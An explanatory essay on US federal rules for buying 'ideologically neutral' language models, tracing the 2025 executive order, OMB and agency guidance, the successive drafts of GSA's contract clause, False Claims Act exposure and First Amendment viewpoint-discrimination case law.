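# What viewpoint neutrality could mean when governments buy language models

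## What has the federal government asked of the language models it buys?

United States federal agencies buy large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft text, summarise documents and answer questions. In July 2025 the president instructed them to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and federal contracts now pass parts of that instruction on to the companies that sell them. American constitutional law has a much older neutrality rule, under which the government generally may not treat speech worse because of the viewpoint it expresses. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination. Nobody has settled whether that law supplies a definition of a neutral model that an official could check and a judge could apply, and much of the answer depends on what the government has put in writing.

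### Where a model's slant comes from

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots are the familiar example. McCarter & English (2026), a law firm writing about government contracts, also lists auto-complete writing aids and translation tools as examples.

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, first trains it on a huge body of text. The model tends to produce views that dominate that text more readily than views that rarely appear in it. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards the kinds of output it prefers, which shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what tone it takes. Somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like, and those decisions include judgments about contested subjects, whether or not anyone planned to make them. Before a user types anything, the model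 also receives a system prompt, a set of standing written instructions that can differ from one customer to another. Filters may then block or replace some of the model's output.

Suppose a federal employee asks a language model whether voter identification laws lower turnout. The reply can take a stance (a position on a question of value or policy) by stating it outright, or through wording, emphasis or a refusal to answer. It might lean because of the training text, because post-training rewarded a certain kind of caution, or because a system prompt steers the model away from elections. The employee sees only the reply and cannot tell which of these caused the lean.

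### How an agency buys one

An agency that wants a model issues a solicitation, a document that describes what it needs and the terms on which it will buy. Companies respond with offers. A contracting officer, who has legal authority to bind the government, signs the contract with a company, called the vendor, and later judges whether the vendor has kept to it.

The vendor often did not make the model. It may be a reseller, or an integrator that builds someone else's model into a larger software product. The main guidance on buying neutral models is memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Its author, Russell Vought, directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. He warned agencies that when they buy a model through a middleman, what they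 can learn about it and what anyone can change in it depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate. A company may therefore promise neutrality for a model whose training data it has never seen and whose post-training it cannot alter.

### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He argued that Americans will depend on AI to learn and get information, and that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort what they are told. He called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most pervasive and destructive of these ideologies. He said he was not eager to regulate models in the private market, and based the order on the government's duty as a buyer.

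His definition of DEI has four parts. Two are fairly concrete: suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, and discriminating on either basis. The third is the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The fourth, by far the hardest to apply, is the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Explaining what scholars mean by systemic racism incorporates the concept in some sense, and so does treating it as established fact, but only the second takes a side.

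Trump cited three incidents as evidence. In one, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the best-known incident, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Trump did not name the product, but the description fits Google's Gemini image generator in 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Gemini had depicted Black and Asian men as founding fathers. Google executives apologised, and the company explained that the tool had overcorrected for diversity, including in "cases that should clearly not show a range."

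Two of the three incidents, including the one that did most to prompt the order, concern pictures, but the order binds agencies only when they buy models that produce "natural-language responses". McCarter & English read it as extending the same principles to other kinds of AI, but in the order Trump only told OMB to list factors that agency heads should weigh before extending them. Vought later told agencies buying image or voice tools to use his guidance "where practicable".

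The order centers on two requirements, the Unbiased AI Principles. Agency heads may buy only models "developed in accordance with" both.

**Truth-seeking.** Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis." They must give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty when the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts.

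**Ideological neutrality.** Models "shall be neutral, nonpartisan tools", which Trump spelled out as tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI." A second sentence addresses the companies: "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs". An exception follows, "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." (LLM is the usual abbreviation for large language model.)

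The first of the two sentences on neutrality concerns the model's outputs, though its verb "manipulate" suggests deliberate interference. The second concerns what the developer meant to put in, so a slant that the model picked up from its training text without the developer noticing would not breach it.

Under the first half of the exception, someone who requests a speech against a carbon tax should get one. The second half lets a developer encode a partisan judgment as long as the user can readily find it. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told OMB to let vendors satisfy this part of the principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and he described it as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". On that reading, a developer that publishes a slanted instruction has complied with the principle's second sentence but may still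 have broken the first, which contains no exception. Neither Trump nor Vought explained how the two sentences fit together. Also, a system prompt filed with the contracting officer is hardly "readily accessible" to the employee using the model.

Trump also gave OMB 120 days to write guidance. It had to account for technical limits, avoid being too prescriptive and, where practicable, not require vendors to hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New contracts must include terms requiring compliance. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, and it binds companies through those contract terms.

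### The case its supporters made

In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order, officials argued that AI will shape how people learn and find information, that ideological bias damages accuracy and public trust, and that a government buying AI tools owes the public reliable ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in a podcast interview quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* that "woke AI" was too trivial a name. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that "rewrites history in real time to serve a current political agenda".

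This point is serious because chatbot users usually cannot see the instructions behind a reply, so they can't discount for its politics the way newspaper readers can once they know a paper's leanings. The same hidden instruction may also shape millions of replies. If the harm is concealment, the exception for judgments accessible to the user begins to make sense, because disclosure would remove that harm.

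Supporters also held that companies introduced the slant on purpose. "It's 100% intentional," the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said, in remarks reprinted in Value the Markets' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. He described teams of employees who write policies and encode them into the systems. Google's account of the Gemini episode partly supports him, since an overcorrection for diversity implies that someone had been correcting for it. But Google presented the Black founding fathers as a failure of that effort, and it is unclear how a rule against *intentionally* encoded judgments applies when a deliberate adjustment has an effect nobody wanted.

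Asked about ideology on a press call, Sacks named the slant the order's backers had in mind: "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. He expected the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, to write contract language setting a standard of "accuracy and truthfulness". He also credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke". Rufo replied that he had helped find DEI ideologies in the "operating constitutions" of these systems, presumably the documents that set out how a model should behave. Government Executive (2025) reported that a senior White House official offered few details on how the government would screen for such ideologies.

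All of the order's examples concern bias in the same political direction, but its operative words are broader. A developer that quietly tuned a model to favour Republicans would also breach the ban on partisan judgments. Critics at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, doubted that officials would apply the ban that way and called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard". Their objection also raises a constitutional issue.

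### What OMB told agencies to do

Vought issued M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. It applies to any language model an agency procures, whatever the intended use, with three exceptions. It does not cover national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military operations, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies also need not apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check these models against the principles before use. Finally, it exempts a contractor's own incidental use of AI, such as in its back office.

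Vought's memo restates the neutrality principle but shortens the phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI" in Trump's executive order to "ideological dogmas", and it doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. DEI is still part of the policy, because a memo cannot amend an executive order and agency heads remain bound by the original. But procurement staff who copy their definitions from the memo end up with a rule that names no particular ideology, which makes it easier to defend as even-handed. The memo keeps the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find word for word.

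Most of the memo concerns documents. In every solicitation for a language model, the agency must request at least these from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer usually separates proper uses from improper ones;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a channel, which can be as simple as an inbox, through which users can report outputs that violate the principles.

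An agency that wants more assurance, such as for a chatbot the public will use, may ask for much more information, covering nearly every layer where slant can enter. This includes training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts (especially on questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation), what the filters restrict, and any changes a reseller has made. Vendors may also have to disclose training done abroad, modifications made to satisfy a foreign or state regulator, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example is a test that gives a model pairs of mirrored political requests from opposing sides and compares the answers.

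He left room for judgment about which principle matters more for a given use. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, he said, truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and include a process for their employees to report violations. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB decides otherwise.

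Vought told agencies to identify certain requirements as material to eligibility and payment. A contract term is material when a breach would matter to the government's decision to pay, and breaking one can expose a vendor to termination or fraud liability. The memo applies this instruction to the requirements "identified in (a) and (b)", and in its appendix those letters mark the two disclosure lists. On the most natural reading, the duty to hand over documents is material, but it remains unclear whether a slanted answer is itself a material breach. Termination for default applies when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" over a specific failure.

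Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* called the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires information. But this understates the burden on agencies, which must still use that information to determine whether a model complies. Vought gave them no test score, threshold or worked example of a violation to help them decide.

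### How Energy and the Pentagon carried it out

The Energy Department filled some of that gap on its own with an acquisition letter on 8 May that borrows the memo's title. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells contracting officers to determine during planning whether a purchase involves AI, record the answer, and insert a ready-made clause into contracts where AI is a predominant function. Management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run government facilities such as the national laboratories, are exempt for now because the department found research uses too complicated to include.

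The letter's definitions follow the memo's and don't mention DEI. The clause itself departs from both the memo and the order. Under it, neutrality means that the system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The word "viewpoint" has a long history in free speech law, but it appears in neither of the principles Trump wrote. The clause also prohibits a lean in any direction and leaves intent out of the definition, so a vendor could breach it through a systematic lean that nobody designed.

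The exception is also narrower. Users may still make an "explicit request for a particular perspective", which corresponds to judgments prompted by the user, but the clause doesn't make an exception for judgments that are readily accessible. A developer that published a slanted system prompt might therefore satisfy Trump's second sentence and still leave its vendor in breach of the Energy Department's clause.

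The vendor's duties are also heavier than OMB's minimum. It must run documented tests for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using paired prompts where feasible, and verify compliance again each year unless the government sets another schedule. It must give advance notice of model changes likely to affect neutrality or accuracy, and fix material instances of systematic bias at its own expense. The clause makes both the principles and the documents material. If the government reasonably finds a material failure, it can notify the vendor in writing and set a period for fixing it. After that, it may withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract. Subcontractors at every tier must accept a version of the same terms, which could extend the duties to a developer whose model reaches the department through a reseller.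 The clause leaves open how large or frequent a bias must be to count as systematic.

The Pentagon at first sought to measure models' objectivity. The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, the secretary ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to "establish benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion within 90 days". Dalton, a critic quoted in the same article, called the deadline unrealistic "for such a fundamentally difficult challenge."

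The guidance that contracting staff received on 20 October 2026 was more modest. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo from John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, with three templates attached. The office that needs the model uses the first to select which disclosures to require. The second provides wording for the solicitation on which documents vendors must submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to its own context and level of risk, so two military offices could buy the same model on different terms.

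M-26-04 still does not cover classified and battlefield systems. In June 2026, however, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it pledges that the national security enterprise will never develop or deploy AI to "embed ideological bias". The pledge covers the government's own conduct, and the fact sheet sets out no matching duty for vendors.

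In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official correspondence, reports and job titles, and the Pentagon office responsible for writing the objectivity benchmarks became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not change existing AI regulations. At the end of the same month, GSA made a change that matters more to vendors by issuing the contract clause that Sacks had predicted, as Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

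## What do the contract clauses require, and what can they enforce?

GSA's clause is number 552.239-7001 in the agency's procurement regulation, the GSAR. Most of it covers who owns the data federal employees type into a model, whether a vendor can train on it, and how quickly someone must report a data breach. Only about a page concerns the accuracy and slant of the model's answers. GSA wrote three versions of that page in seven months, and a vendor could have complied with one while violating another.

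### Three versions of one duty

GSA posted the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026. It repeated both Unbiased AI Principles from Trump's order nearly word for word, with DEI as the example of an ideological dogma. The draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles.

GSA's draft changed the order's neutrality principle with two small edits. In the order, Trump told developers not to encode partisan judgments intentionally. The draft put that duty on the contractor, even if it was only a reseller. It also left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find. Read literally, the draft would have stopped a vendor from setting up a debate-practice tool to argue one party's side, even if the vendor did so openly.

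The March draft also barred systems from refusing to produce outputs because of a company's "discretionary policies". This matters for neutrality because a refusal can express a stance. GSA removed the provision in its second draft, published on 17 June. Lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block compare the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

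They found that the June draft was narrower than March's in most respects but stricter on bias. GSA deleted the words "commercial efforts", so vendors had to "ensure" compliance without that qualification. It dropped the reference to DEI and prohibited manipulation in favour of any ideological dogma. It also listed places where slant might enter, including training data selection, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), system prompts and retrieved documents. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never answer a factual question wrongly, so on a literal reading every vendor would eventually have been in breach.

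The version issued in late September has much weaker wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual prompts and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The new version keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty but drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most of the language about Unbiased AI Principles.

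| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be truthful; prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity; admit uncertainty | Same substance | Prioritise accuracy, science and objectivity; admit uncertainty |
| Neutrality | Be nonpartisan; no manipulation for dogmas "such as" DEI; no intentional partisan judgments | Same substance without DEI, plus a list of places where slant can enter | No express duty |
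| Level of effort | "Commercial efforts" to ensure | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Government testing | At any time, with its own benchmarks | At any time, unannounced | Government keeps the right to test, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer as a percentage of contract value | At most 25% of the affected order |

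In March, GSA asked for a system that was "truthful in responding" to factual prompts. In the new accuracy sentence, GSA dropped "truthful" and asked only for a system that will "respond" to them. The sentence also has a second "must" just before the words about uncertainty, so a strict reader could argue that "reasonable efforts" does not soften that part. A judge would probably read the whole sentence as a single duty to make reasonable efforts, but GSA could have avoided the argument by adding a comma and repeating a verb.

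A bigger mismatch with the order is that GSA's clause now imposes only a softened form of truth-seeking, while Trump told agencies to require compliance with both principles in their contracts. An agency that relies on the clause alone has arguably not done what the order requires. It can add its own language, as the Energy Department did, and the vendor must then promise neutrality again, on whatever terms that agency chooses.

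### What critics said about neutrality, and how GSA answered

In a notice to industry about the March draft, GSA (2026) wrote that it would consider comments but not formally respond to them, so the best guide to its answers is what it changed in the draft. After GSA issued the clause, a spokesperson gave Will one general reply, saying the agency was incorporating feedback to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the terms more commercially workable.

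Four advocacy groups signed a joint letter on the June draft: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Upturn. They named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern, and GSA cut the list of principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told Will that the reduced version would have "significantly fewer harmful effects". He still thought an official could read the accuracy duty broadly and use it to "force the hand of a vendor".

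Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah". She said the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", but acknowledged that the order limited how much GSA could change while it remained in effect. She influenced another part of the clause more directly. In July she proposed a test for which records of the government's AI use deserve protection, and GSA adopted a similar one.

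EFF is most troubled by the provisions that GSA kept. Vendors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government also still reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that GSA has used since March without defining it. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, worried that the phrase could be code for a decision that certain content is ideological "and therefore we won't work with you", though she did not object to testing for bias.

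"Unsolicited" has a fairly natural meaning. A speech against a carbon tax is unsolicited if the user only asked about fuel prices, but not if the user requested it. "Ideological" is harder to interpret. One official might consider an answer about a policy's effects on different racial groups ideological, while another might consider it ordinary statistics, and the clause provides no way to decide between them.

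Trade associations mostly argued about what a vendor can promise. In April, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, warned that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the federal market. In August, the coalition told GSA that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, a software industry group, asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts". GSA gave them most of what they wanted by adopting "reasonable efforts" and dropping the neutrality duty.

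*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked for principles that would exempt developers' good-faith choices about training data, and for time for vendors to fix problems. GSA then deleted the principles, which made the first request much less urgent. GSA went against the second request in at least one respect, because it can now suspend a model without waiting for a performance problem.

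### Who answers for somebody else's model

GSA's March terms made the vendor responsible for the compliance of any "service provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not it was a subcontractor. The terms made no allowance for a reseller's limited ability to change a developer's model.

For the June draft, GSA divided these companies into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote a supplementary clause for each. The vendor still had overall responsibility. It also needed attestations from companies in all four roles, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) of Holland & Knight pointed out that these terms would reach companies with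 no part in the main contract. Pullin and colleagues added that some of these companies might not know they were supporting a government contract.

Several companies objected to the arrangement. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, told GSA that making it answer for "every aspect of how a third party's probabilistic AI system functions" was irrational and contrary to procurement law. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, objected on behalf of publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a publisher may never see government data and has no relationship with the agency, so it cannot agree to the duties. Nvidia warned that the draft would therefore exclude these models from federal contracts. Microsoft also raised concerns about third-party and open models, Will reported.

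The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, made the same complaint about open-weight developers and asked for a phased introduction (PSC, 2026). Palantir went furthest, urging GSA to withdraw the whole proposal, partly because it thought the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

GSA did not withdraw it but largely accepted a principle that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had stated: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". According to Wiley's summary of the issued text, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a subcontractor is now a company that handles government data and supplies the vendor or another subcontractor. The vendor must pass the clause on to those subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. It must also use best efforts to check them when choosing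 and supervising them. The vendor shows compliance through their attestations and its own records of those checks.

This affects two common kinds of purchase differently. If a reseller sells access to a closed model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer handles government data, so the clause applies to it. If an integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the model's publisher handles no government data and has no obligations under the clause. The integrator alone is then responsible for a model it had no part in originally training. The "reasonable efforts" standard eases that burden, since an integrator's reasonable efforts presumably extend only to what it can change, but the words "design, train, and configure" fit a developer much better than an integrator.

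GSA therefore only partly addressed Palantir's objection. The vendor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, and its own terms of service cannot override it. But GSA made some allowance for events outside the vendor's control. When a developer retires a model, for example, the vendor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

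### Acting on a slanted model

Suppose an agency places a $2 million order with a reseller for an assistant that helps staff answer letters from the public. The developer updates the model, and the assistant's drafts about the minimum wage begin to favour one side.

The contracting officer can start by requesting documents. GSA's March draft limited the contractor's duty to supply them to "existing commercial documentation", though the list was long and included known political biases, limitations and the methods used to detect violations of the principles. By June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA had added protection for trade secrets. The issued clause also entitles the agency to a summary of recorded steps, such as which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. The summary might show that the assistant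 drew on an advocacy group's website, but it would not show a lean that came from post-training. GSA cautions in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

The reseller may also have to report to the agency, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases bias in outputs, weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful. The report must describe the change, its purpose and the negative effects found. Zava points out that the seven days start when the vendor *identifies* the change, so the notice can arrive long after the slanted drafts have gone out. A vendor that seldom tests for bias will also identify few such changes, and so have few to report.

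A separate provision requires the vendor to use reasonable efforts to provide access to a new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. Agency staff could put the same minimum-wage questions to both models before the new one takes over.

Officials may also run the government's own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on the assistant as their staff use it, system prompt included. The vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools. In March GSA reserved the right to keep its questions and methods secret. In June it agreed to reveal them, but only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a vendor. Neither Will nor Zava mentions which rule, if either, made it into the issued clause. GSA has a good reason to hide the questions before a test, because a developer that knew them could train the model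 to pass. Secrecy is much harder to defend afterwards, since a vendor can't contest a score without seeing the questions and methods that produced it.

A bad score would not by itself prove a breach. If the assistant wrote that all economists agree about the minimum wage's effect on jobs, the officer could invoke the duties on accuracy and uncertainty. If every sentence was true but the drafts always opened with one side's arguments, the officer would have to base the complaint on "objectivity", which might cover it. But GSA deleted an express neutrality duty from the same clause, and a vendor's lawyer would argue that the clause therefore no longer requires neutrality.

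The agency can stop using the assistant without proving that the model was slanted. GSA kept the right to suspend use "at any time", and the issued wording no longer ties a suspension to performance issues. Federal agencies can also generally end a contract for their own convenience, paying for the work done and some of the costs of stopping.

Unlike termination for convenience, termination for cause requires proof. It is also more serious because it damages the vendor's record and can cost it money. Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft required the government to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. This matches Trump's order, which provides for a reasonable time to cure. A vendor can challenge the termination before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, where the government has to justify its decision. If the government fails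 to do so, the termination normally becomes one for convenience.

At that hearing, the main question under the issued clause would be whether the vendor made reasonable efforts. A reseller that compared the old and new models, reported the change and adjusted the system prompt would have a good defense even if the drafts still favored one side, while one that ignored staff complaints for six months would not. A contracting officer can check this because efforts leave records, but the standard doesn't specify what those efforts should achieve on a contested question.

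If the termination stood, the reseller would owe decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the affected order, which is $500,000 in this case. The cap matters most to smaller vendors, which in March faced costs with no stated limit.

### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act can cost a vendor far more. It punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or causes someone else to submit one. The penalty is three times the government's loss, plus a further sum for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so an engineer who has seen a vendor's internal bias tests could start a case even if no contracting officer wanted one.

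An invoice for a chatbot lists a product and a price, and rarely contains an obvious lie. The Supreme Court dealt with that kind of claim for payment in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that many of the staff were unlicensed or unsupervised. The clinic had still billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, using codes for specific services and types of professional.

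The justices unanimously held that a claim for payment can be false because of what it leaves out. In the circumstances they considered, the claimant makes specific representations about what it provided, and these are misleading half-truths because it doesn't disclose that it broke a requirement. The broken requirement must also be material, meaning it has a natural tendency to influence the decision to pay.

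The Court called this test demanding. A label in the contract helps show materiality but does not settle it, and neither does the government's option to refuse payment. Small breaches aren't material. How officials respond to breaches is often better evidence. A breach is probably material if they regularly refuse to pay when they learn of that kind of breach, but paying in full despite knowing about it is strong evidence that it isn't.

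If the government keeps paying a vendor after learning of a violation, the continued payment counts in the vendor's favour. This limits how much Vought's instruction to mark disclosure requirements as material can achieve, and it limits the Energy Department's clause in the same way. If officials find political slant in a model through their own benchmarks and renew the order a month later, they will have given the vendor its best defence. The issued GSA clause makes this situation more likely because the vendor must report any material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. A vendor that reports promptly can point to any later payments in its defence, while one that hides the problem loses this protection and looks as though it had something to conceal.

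Vague wording gives vendors less protection than they might hope. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a company knowingly submitted a false claim depends on what it actually knew and believed at the time, not on whether its lawyers later find a reasonable reading of an ambiguous term under which it complied. So a vendor whose emails showed that it thought its model fell short on "objectivity" would have trouble using the word's vagueness to deny knowledge, though it could still argue that its claim was not false.

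A lawsuit over a slanted paragraph still seems unlikely to succeed under the GSA clause. The vendor promised efforts, so a whistleblower would have to show that it billed the government knowing it had not made those efforts. False documents are the more realistic danger. If a developer's model card reported no significant political bias while its own tests had found plenty, a whistleblower would have a specific statement to prove false. A reseller that passed the card on in good faith probably would not have known it was false, as liability requires. The developer could be liable for causing the false claim even if it never signed a federal contract.

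### Where the clause applies now

GSA put the clause into effect through a class deviation, an authorised departure from its published regulation that officials can use before formal rulemaking. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, explained how class deviations work in a January memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which GSA later updated to include the clause. Under the memo, contracting staff may use the new text at once and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date, which is 19 October for this clause. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it. This gives current vendors some of the gradual introduction that the Professional Services Council wanted, but at the government's discretion.

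The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if the model handles government data. GSA's June draft had excluded models embedded in common products such as word processors. The clause still does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

The clause's reach depends most on whether GSA adds it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government order from. GSA revises the catalogue's terms through periodic "refreshes". GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported in March that GSA had first planned to add the clause in Refresh 31, then moved it to Refresh 32 after industry objected. By October, GSA planned to add it in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November.

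It is unclear whether GSA kept to that date. Even if it did, companies already on the Schedule would not all have accepted the clause by early December. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, expected vendors to have 60 days to accept the change, a period that would run from 6 November into January 2027.

Formal rulemaking apparently had not begun by late November. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presented the June draft as a way to gather views before choosing between a deviation, a rulemaking or both, although some lawyers called it a proposed rule. GSA has promised a full round of public comment when the rulemaking starts. Will found no dates for it in October, and Zava still described it as upcoming on 27 November. Until the rulemaking,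 the deviation remains in force unless GSA rescinds it.

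## What does viewpoint discrimination mean in First Amendment law?

The Energy Department's clause bars a model from favouring or disfavouring any "viewpoint", a word whose meaning judges have spent decades working out. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against federal, state and local government, and judges applying it are far more hostile to rules that depend on a speaker's opinion than to rules that depend on anything else about the speech.

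Suppose a city regulates the signs people put up in their front gardens. A size limit applies whatever is written on the sign. A ban on all signs about elections restricts subject matter, because it covers every opinion on one topic. A ban on signs that name a living person without permission covers any topic, but an inspector still has to read a sign to know whether the ban applies. A ban on signs criticising the mayor is viewpoint-based, because it still allows signs that approve of the mayor. Lawyers call all three bans content-based, but they treat the ban on criticism as a separate category.

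Courts presume that a content-based rule is unconstitutional. The government usually has to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that it rarely passes. Courts make exceptions for a few long-established categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and "fighting words" (insults likely to start a fight).

Viewpoint-based rules are even less likely to survive in court. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court wrote that governments must "nearly always" abstain from them. Justice Elena Kagan explained in a separate opinion that such rules skew the public debate through which people find out what is true, and suggest that officials acted out of hostility to an idea. A ban on all election signs may be a terrible law, but it silences the mayor's supporters as well as the critics. These limits apply to rules about private speech,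 but the government may take sides when it speaks for itself.

### A student newspaper and a burning cross

Officials rarely write rules that openly target an opinion, such as a ban on criticising the mayor. The harder cases involve rules that appear to restrict a subject but may also disfavour an opinion.

In 1990, students at the University of Virginia founded *Wide Awake*, a newspaper that promoted Christian perspectives. The university refused to pay the paper's printing costs from a fund that supported other student groups, because university guidelines excluded religious views, according to the Student Press Law Center's case summary, *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (1995). The university argued that it had only excluded a subject, religion. Five justices disagreed, because the students had lost funding for writing from a religious standpoint about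 matters such as racism and eating disorders, which a secular paper could have covered with the university's money.

The four dissenters pointed out that the guidelines excluded atheist papers as well as Christian ones. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered for the majority that silencing several voices skews a debate "in multiple ways". All nine justices accepted that the university could not take sides, but they disagreed about whether the sides were Christians and atheists or religious and secular writers.

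Three years earlier, in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court had considered the case of a teenager accused of burning a homemade cross in a black family's yard. The city charged him under an ordinance against symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had read the ordinance to cover only fighting words, which a city may ban. All nine justices still found it unconstitutional, though only four joined Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion.

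Scalia argued that a government's power to ban a category of speech does not let it ban only certain opinions within that category. A city may ban obscenity, for example, but not only the obscenity that criticises the city government. St. Paul had singled out abuse on certain subjects and left people free to use equally vicious words about someone's politics or union membership. He thought the city had also taken sides in practice, because one side of a debate could use insults that the other could not. A demonstrator could hold up a sign insulting all "anti-Catholic bigots" but not one insulting all "papists".

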